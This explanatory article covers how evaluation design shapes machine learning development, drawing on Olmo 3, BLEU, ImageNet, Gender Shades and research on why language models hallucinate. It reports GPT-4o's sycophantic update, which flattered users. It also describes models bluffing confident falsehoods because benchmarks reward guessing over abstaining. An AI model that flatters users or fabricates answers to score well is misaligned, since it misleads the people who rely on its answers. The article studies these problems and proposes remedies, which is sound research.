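# How evaluation design shapes model development and the detection of weaknesses in machine learning

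## What is an evaluation, and which development decisions depend on it?

An evaluation is any procedure that runs a model on chosen inputs and judges the outputs. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on the examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of parameters. Nobody can tell from these numbers how well a model will translate a letter or spot a tumour, so developers have to run it and check its outputs. They produce many candidate versions of a model and choose which few to keep mostly by score, so the way they test affects the model they end up with.

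### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a property of interest, which is what the developer wants to know about the model. The tasks are specific inputs used as a proxy for that property. A grader decides whether each output is acceptable, and a metric turns those decisions into a number.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an assistant that books flights. The property being evaluated is whether customers can rely on the assistant to book what they ask for. The tasks might be a few dozen written requests, each with a mock airline database behind it. A careless grader would accept any final message that announces a booking, while a better one would check the database for the reservation.

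The last element is the metric, which can change the score even when the assistant, tasks and grader stay the same. Suppose the assistant succeeds on three out of four attempts. One common metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Another, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For three attempts, pass@k is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^k is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may reasonably care about pass@k, while an airline probably cares about pass^k.

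Graders that use software checks are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer that comes in an unexpected form. An LLM judge (a large language model used as a grader) can grade free text, but its verdicts vary and need to be checked against human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Accepting a bad output is a false positive, and rejecting a good one is a false negative. Anthropic gives an example of a false negative. Its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the benchmark marked it as a failure.

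### How the metric picks the model

The choice of metric alone can determine which of two models looks better. In a medical example, 20 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A flags nobody, while Model B flags 16 of the ill patients and 40 healthy ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found, of 20 | 0 | 16 |
| False alarms, of 980 healthy patients | 0 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 980 | 956 |
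| Accuracy | 98% | 95.6% |
| Share of ill patients found | 0% | 80% |

A developer who goes by accuracy keeps A, which is useless. One who goes by the share of ill patients found keeps B.

Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. If missing an ill patient is c times as bad as a false alarm, A's mistakes add up to 20c and B's to 4c + 40, so B is the better model whenever c is above 2.5. That is surely the case for a dangerous and treatable illness, but maybe not for a mild one with a risky follow-up procedure. The share of ill patients found isn't a safe metric on its own either, since a model that flags all 1,000 people scores 100%. Choosing a metric means deciding how much each kind of mistake matters, even if nobody has thought about it.

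### Training, validation and test data

A model that had memorised its training examples would get all of them right but might fail on new ones, so developers divide their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and developers use the validation set to compare settings and versions. They use the held-out test set for neither purpose, so that the score on it estimates performance on new cases.

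Validation and testing need separate data because repeatedly adjusting a method against the same test set can produce an apparent improvement by chance. A course handout, the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, gives the example of a researcher comparing her own method, B, with another method, A. Both are reliably right on 40% of cases and no better than a coin flip on the rest, so both have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test set of 100 items, A happens to get 68% and B gets 64%. She changes a setting and gets 62%. After eight experiments B reaches 77%, so she stops and reports a large improvement. But B's true accuracy is still 70%, and her changes only affected which guesses happened to be right. If every run guesses afresh on the 60 uncertain items, a single run has slightly under a 5% chance of scoring 77% or more, and eight runs have about a 30% chance of producing at least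 one such score.

If she had done her tinkering on a validation set, a single run on untouched test data would probably have exposed the mistake. This is why textbooks advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, contrasts this advice with actual practice, in which popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

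### The stages of training

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and picks up most of its general knowledge. Finetuning trains that model further, either on narrower data, such as worked examples of good answers, or with a reward. Finetuning with a reward is called reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader's scores therefore shape the model's parameters directly, as well as helping developers choose between finished models.

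### What the scores decide

Companies seldom publish how they choose between versions of a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory built a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters, and includes many of the datasets it tried and dropped.

The team had to decide early what the model should train on. They had about nine trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other text, and wanted a training set of about six trillion. To find good proportions, they trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of benchmark tasks. They then fitted formulas that predict a mixture's scores from its proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. Their metric was bits per byte, which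 measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower scores are better.

As a check on the method, they also aimed it at narrower targets and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture:

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
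| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Tuned for all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture performs best on its own target, which directly shows that the choice of evaluation changes the model, at least at this small scale. However, a mixture tuned for a different target still got at least half of the available improvement in every column, so a good deal of the benefit of tuning seems to be shared across targets.

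Choosing data this way relies on small models to predict which data will work best for large ones, and the predictions are sometimes wrong. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of 25 pretraining datasets, found that ranking them with a small model (150 million parameters, for instance) correctly identified the better dataset for a one-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairwise comparisons.

Developers also use evaluations to choose important training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When finetuning the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on worked examples, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results. Evaluation took between 10 and 20% of their computing budget while they were developing the finetuning recipe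 on a smaller model.

A training run also produces several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and developers have to choose among them. The team shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark score, tested each with informal "vibe-test" questions, then blended two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates.

The team faced a harder choice after the first release, when it extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Scores rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. But the score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team made the later version its flagship, which seems sensible for a model meant to reason. A developer who cared mainly about conversation might have kept the earlier one.

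Evaluations also inform the decision to release a model. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that proved sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI (2025) explained afterwards that before a launch it runs fixed test sets for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, and has experts try the model in what it calls "vibe checks". According to the company's account, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the model had responded well. It soon withdrew the update and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) to expand its evaluations. This is one company's account of one failure, and a sycophancy score might not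 have changed the decision, but without one the only evidence against launching was a few testers' unease.

### Public benchmarks and internal evaluations

According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI used two kinds of fixed test sets, public ones such as the science test GPQA and similar private ones. The two kinds serve different purposes.

A benchmark is a shared evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed metric, which lets people compare models from different developers. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes the basic procedure: split the data, allow anything on the training part, rank models on the test part and let their builders compete. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method gains acceptance in the field largely by beating the best existing score. Hardt observes that technology executives also report their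 companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

Internal evaluations can be much simpler. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. For its own programming assistant, Claude Code, it began by evaluating narrow areas such as concision and file edits. It separates capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% so that a drop warns developers that a change has broken something. A developer can fit internal tests closely to its product and revise them at any time, but outsiders usually can't check them or use them to compare different companies' models.

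Developers also use public benchmarks internally. Ettinger and colleagues guided the development of the base Olmo models with a suite built largely from public benchmarks, but held back four others to run only after release. For the developers, the suite worked like a validation set and the other four benchmarks like a held-out test set.

### Goodhart's law and other ways a score can mislead

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Hardt reads it as a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. This loss of value can happen even if nobody cheats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that people who select training data already refine their methods against standard benchmarks, so the benchmarks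 guide the work as well as measure it.

Scores can also mislead for reasons other than Goodhart's law, and these call for different remedies. Sometimes the evaluation measures the wrong thing from the start, as accuracy did with the 1,000 patients. Such an evaluation lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the property it is said to measure. Adding another 10,000 patients would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of accuracy more precise.

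More data helps when the problem is noise, meaning that the score would differ on another run or another sample of tasks. Ettinger and colleagues ran their finetuned models and several competitors three times each, and found that scores on GPQA typically varied by about 1.5 points from run to run, compared with 0.25 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A one-point lead on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. They also removed some yes-or-no tests from the base models' suite because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one.

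Finally, developers may have optimised the model for the test, so that a score which used to be informative now overstates what the model can do. The Olmo team came close to this when they generated 100 new problems in the style of each of the 7,500 training problems for MATH. A short trial with this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a different mathematics test, by 13.9 points, so the improvement was not limited to MATH. But the MMLU score fell by about two points, and in general it fell further the more tightly a dataset was aimed at mathematics tests, an effect the team called "overcooking".

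Such gains can be checked on tasks not used in development, and results were mixed on the four benchmarks that the team held back. The 32-billion-parameter base model beat Marin, a comparable open model, on all four. It trailed Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of the same size, by about 3 points on the mathematics tests used in development and by 11 on the held-back mathematics test. Optimisation against the development tests could explain the larger gap, but so could differences in difficulty or subject matter between the tests, or contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included test questions or answers.

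## Do benchmarks change what researchers and companies build?

A laboratory can measure how an evaluation affects a model by changing the evaluation and training again, as the Olmo team did with its data mixtures. The evidence about whole research fields is weaker because nobody can rerun a field's history with different benchmarks. Much of that evidence comes from cases where research changed direction after a shared test appeared.

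### The common task method and ImageNet

In the 1960s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results fell far short of the promises, and funding collapsed in the 1970s. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes what became known as the common task method, which DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne introduced when the agency resumed funding in 1986. Each task had a detailed definition and a numerical measure of success. Laboratories worked on shared data, and a neutral government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared the test data and ran the evaluations.

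Funders had good reason to want an outside test. In early work on character recognition, one team reported that its method read 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly. When other researchers rebuilt the method and ran it on a dataset they shared with several laboratories, it read 19.6% correctly.

Researchers complained about the new testing regime, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But they also began testing their systems as often as every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. Those unfunded laboratories are the best sign that the tests themselves attracted researchers, because the effect of the method is otherwise hard to separate from that of the grants that came with it.

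Accounts differ on how DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, affected the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simpler statistical approaches, and that this helped bring on a long decline in funding. Orr and Kang credit the common task method with restoring funders' trust. Both could be right if money moved from one kind of AI to statistical methods.

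In the 2012 ImageNet contest, entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses about each test photograph. For an eight-layer neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all five guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best competing entry. Neural networks had been out of fashion in computer vision, but within about two years nearly all the leading entries used them.

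The large margin was hard to dismiss because sceptics already accepted the test, but that doesn't show that the benchmark caused the switch. ImageNet was also the training data, so the contest's effect as a test can't be separated from the dataset's effect as training material. Graphics processors had also only recently made it practical to train such a large network, and a network this good might have won people over a year or two later anyway.

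### BLEU and machine translation

The influence of a metric is easier to trace in machine translation, because developers built the metric into their systems. Checking whether a change to a system had helped used to be slow and expensive, because people who knew both languages had to judge the translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a formula that compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations of the same text.

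BLEU counts how many of the machine's single words also occur in the human translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as the human translation contains it. If the four resulting fractions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the machine's translation is at least as long as the human one, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the human translation and c is the length of the machine's.

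Suppose the human translation is "the minister resigned on Friday after the vote". Three machine translations would score as follows:

| Machine translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister resigned on Friday before the vote | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| the vote before the minister resigned on Friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| after the vote the minister stepped down on Friday | 7/9 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

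Only the last translation is correct, and it scores zero because it shares no sequence of four words with the human translation. In practice, developers add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula, and sometimes use several human translations, which averages out many chance differences in wording.

BLEU let developers test an idea and get a score within minutes. In 2003 Franz Och showed how to set the internal weights of a statistical translation system by searching for the values that scored best on a chosen metric, such as BLEU. Once developers worked this way, their choice of metric directly affected the system they built.

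In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn pointed out that a translation's matching pieces can often be shuffled without lowering its score, as in the first two rows above. They also found real cases in which BLEU ranked systems in the wrong order. In a 2005 NIST evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because people who spoke only English had edited the machine's output. But BLEU also placed Systran, a fully automatic system based on hand-written rules, well below statistical systems that human judges did not prefer to it. The three researchers concluded that BLEU was reasonable for tracking small changes to one system but unreliable for comparing systems that work in different ways. This is a worrying flaw in a field's main metric, since new approaches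 by definition work differently from existing ones.

Later studies had far more data. Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few very bad systems could make a metric's agreement with human judges look much better than it was among good systems. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Tom Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft used 2.3 million human judgments of more than 4,000 systems. BLEU picked the same winner as the human judges in about 75% of comparisons between two systems, while COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, did so in about 83%. Kocmi and colleagues argued that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models. Their data show that BLEU often picked the worse of two existing systems, but can't show which better systems were never built. Metrics like COMET have since largely taken over in translation research,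 and LLM judges are now common too.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Famous episodes may not be typical. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) looks for a general pattern in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. It divides the field into 133 communities, each working on a task such as face recognition, and counts 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

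Koch and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, for each community and each year from 2015 to 2020. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if everyone uses the same one. The median community in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as if researchers had used five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker in language research.

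Many communities also relied on datasets built for other tasks. In half of the computer vision communities, these borrowed datasets accounted for at least 72% of use. Only about 7.5% of image generation papers evaluated their models on a dataset designed for that task. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

All this evidence is correlational. Researchers may concentrate on a dataset because it is good or because comparing methods requires a common test. Some datasets also need resources that few institutions have. Koch and colleagues suggest that the institutions behind popular datasets can steer the field's agenda, but they say that showing this was beyond the scope of their study. They counted datasets and did not measure whether methods became more alike.

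### The benchmark lottery

If a field concentrates on a few tests, it matters how much the results depend on the choice of tests. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took existing results from four popular multi-task benchmarks and recalculated the rankings using fewer or different tasks.

SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, has eight tasks, from which 70 different sets of four can be chosen. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by their average score on each set and found six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 sets gave a different top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so small differences, including chance ones, could easily reorder them.

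The other benchmarks covered more varied methods and showed the same sensitivity. On a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. This measure is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, so 0.60 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 80% of model pairs. A few tasks had a negative correlation with the overall score. On Long Range Arena, a test of models that handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks listed.

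The recalculation kept the models the same and changed only the choice of tasks, so it tests how that choice affects rankings. It doesn't show what researchers would have built if the rankings had been different. On that question, Dehghani and colleagues offer an argument about GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them had used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. Such tasks suit the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because it can relate each word in one text to each word in the other. Other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs, such as convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows.

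The choice of GLUE tasks plausibly helped Transformers become dominant, but it probably explains only a small part of their dominance, because they went on to succeed on a very wide range of problems. The argument is more convincing about why a benchmark stays in use. Reviewers ask why a paper has no results on the usual benchmark, so researchers include them whether or not the benchmark suits their method, and later reviewers expect the same.

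### What companies do with a score

Companies don't always use the system that scores best on a benchmark, even one they set themselves. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people took part. The team that won in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used the complete system. According to Orr and Kang, Netflix's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The company had also moved into streaming, where it could see what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings.

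AI companies spend money on benchmark scores today. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But a company can pay for a high-scoring test run without changing its product. Comparing products that an evaluation covered with similar products that it left out is more informative.

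### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited face analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing benchmarks contained mostly lighter-skinned people. In one from the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final decisions about skin type, using a standard six-point scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test. The researchers then scored four slices (subsets of test cases that share a feature) separately.

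The programs' overall error rates in 2017 ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

A less balanced test would have hidden much of this. With the same error rate in each group, IBM's program would have had an overall error rate of about 5% on a test with the government benchmark's mix of people, instead of 12.1%. Differences in photograph quality between countries were another possible explanation, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African photographs alone. On those, Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, getting 23.8% of them wrong.

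The companies received the results in December 2017, and the study named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the new versions in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
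|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, performed about as the audited companies had a year earlier, as we would expect if the audit had caused the improvement. The timing also fits, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. It seems very likely that the audit at least sped up the audited companies' improvement.

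The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement the audit caused. Its biggest gap is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their programs might have been even worse then and improved just as fast as those of the audited companies. The companies also weren't chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large companies with public demonstrations of their software, while Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

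The pattern of improvement also does not show that the companies made a special effort on the faces the audit had singled out, because a generally better program could have produced similar numbers. Errors fell most in percentage points for darker-skinned women, but this group had started with the highest error rate. In relative terms, its errors fell by 93% at Microsoft, 88% at Face++ and 51% at IBM, compared with 92%, 84% and 64% for all faces.

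Even if the audit caused the whole difference, the test itself would account for only part of it, because the companies also faced press coverage, comparison with named competitors and a threat to their reputations. An unpublicized evaluation with the same findings might have achieved much less.

It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this test. The photographs stayed private between the two audits, but the published study explained how to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. This was far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found because IBM counted only cases in which its program was at least 99% confident. NIST later tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces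 as for white ones.

### Did competition on benchmarks help the field?

Evidence that benchmarks influence what people build doesn't show whether that influence is good. Moritz Hardt thinks competition on benchmarks has, on the whole, driven progress. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he still accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow research goals, gaming, social bias and an advantage for large companies.

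He argues that if progress in AI is real, and climbing leaderboards has been the main way the field advanced, then benchmarks must in some sense have worked. ImageNet supported better and better models for nearly a decade. Developers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and moved the promising ones to ImageNet, which saved a lot of computing. This approach relied on success on one dataset carrying over to another, and researchers later found that rankings of models from this period largely did carry over to new data.

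Hardt calls this hindsight rather than a scientific lesson, which seems right. We can't compare these thirty years with a version of the field that had no benchmarks, and processors also became much faster and data far more plentiful over the same period.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the critics' most developed case in *Position*, using the biological idea of exaptation. An exaptation is a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become important for a new purpose, but only if someone keeps working on them while they seem useless. If benchmark scores largely decide who gets published, funded and hired, fewer people can risk working on an idea that scores badly, and some ideas that would have mattered later will disappear.

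They give several examples from AI. In the late 1990s, researchers switched from neural networks to another method, support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the day. An early neural approach to translation appeared in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Part of the mathematics behind backpropagation, the method that trains modern neural networks, comes from a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, work that no AI benchmark would have rewarded.

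These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. All of these ideas survived, and several mainly needed faster computers and more data, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that ranked neural networks low in 2000 may have accurately measured what they could do with the computers of the time. The ImageNet contest is even evidence for the opposite conclusion, since it gave an unfashionable method a chance to beat the favourites on equal terms.

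Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can identify which ideas were lost because of benchmarks. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they accept that computing costs and the role of industry contribute to this. The comparison is a fair reason to value variety, but it doesn't show how much variety benchmarks have removed or how much proven work to give up for more of it.

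Lotfi and colleagues don't want to abolish benchmarks, so their disagreement with Hardt is smaller than it sounds. They propose that conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for performance, and that funders protect unusual projects for a limited period. They admit that some of this work would fail. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that research that doesn't produce a score, such as studies in which affected people help assess a model's impact, may struggle to get attention, though this too is an argument rather than a measured effect.

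Lotfi and colleagues' argument is stronger for newer goals, such as making models safe, interpretable or aligned with human values, because people still disagree about what these terms mean. Image recognition has right answers and a game of Go has a clear winner, and decades of experience suggest that higher scores on such tasks went with real progress. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the newer goals need measurement, but they object to choosing research by its scores before anyone has checked that the scores reflect the goal.

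## How does the scoring rule change a model's behaviour?

One of those newer goals is a model that admits when it doesn't know something. Most of the best-known benchmarks give no credit for this, so it is a good case for tracing how a scoring rule affects a model's behaviour.

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that they persist partly because developers grade models like students in an exam where a wrong answer loses no marks. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,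 2026), added an experiment.

### Where the false answers come from

The argument starts with pretraining, before anyone grades the model's answers. A model that reads enough text learns to spell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has rarely seen a particular person's birthday can only produce a plausible date.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this under simplified conditions. If a model's probabilities match its training text well overall, its rate of false statements about arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear often. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the model can make false statements even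 without bad data, though bad data can increase the rate.

This applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and the rest of the argument is about why that training hasn't fully worked.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

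A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Someone who wants answers only when the chance of being right is above a threshold t can set L = t/(1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1, a 75% threshold requires 3, and a 90% threshold requires 9. Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive because it rescales the scores.

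For example, suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40, as if it were picking blindly from four options. On average it would score as follows:

| | Abstains when unsure | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 40 |
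| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −20 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts the guesser 10 points ahead and doesn't show its 30 false statements. Exam boards have long known about this problem. Several Indian entrance exams take marks off for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

### How major benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common the problem is by examining ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. They included science and general knowledge exams (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam), mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

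The exception was WildBench, where LLM judges rate replies to real chat messages from 1 to 10. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. LLM graders also sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly raises the expected score from bluffing on any benchmark that uses them.

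Developers could add a separate test for hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model that learns to abstain gains points on that test and loses them on almost all the others. They contrast this with a chatbot's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly", which a single dedicated evaluation can fix because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

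The count of nine out of ten probably overstates the problem. Kalai and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their popularity, and some have little to do with factual claims. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. On SWE-bench, a failed attempt is often harmless because a programmer can test the code and discard it if it fails. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, says that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming, but that a model should never make up facts.

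### Stating the rule in the question

A fixed penalty also has a drawback, because the right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A good model should then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and hold back when the penalty is large.

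They tested the idea in February 2026 with four models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They wanted to know which scoring rules would favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The scores below are averages per question, before and after adding this consistency check:

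| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

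The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the scoring rule was unstated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a developer who judged the model by accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. Their numbers support this, but most of the effect comes from the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the check already improves the score when the prompt doesn't mention the rule. Stating the rule reverses the result only for plain accuracy, where the researchers used a different procedure. There the prompt told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. A gain of a point or two from choosing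 between two answers is unsurprising.

The table also gives direct evidence that a scoring rule can change behaviour, at least when the model can read it. Without the consistency check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which often abstained by default, gave more right answers when told to guess. But the models didn't adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by not answering any questions.

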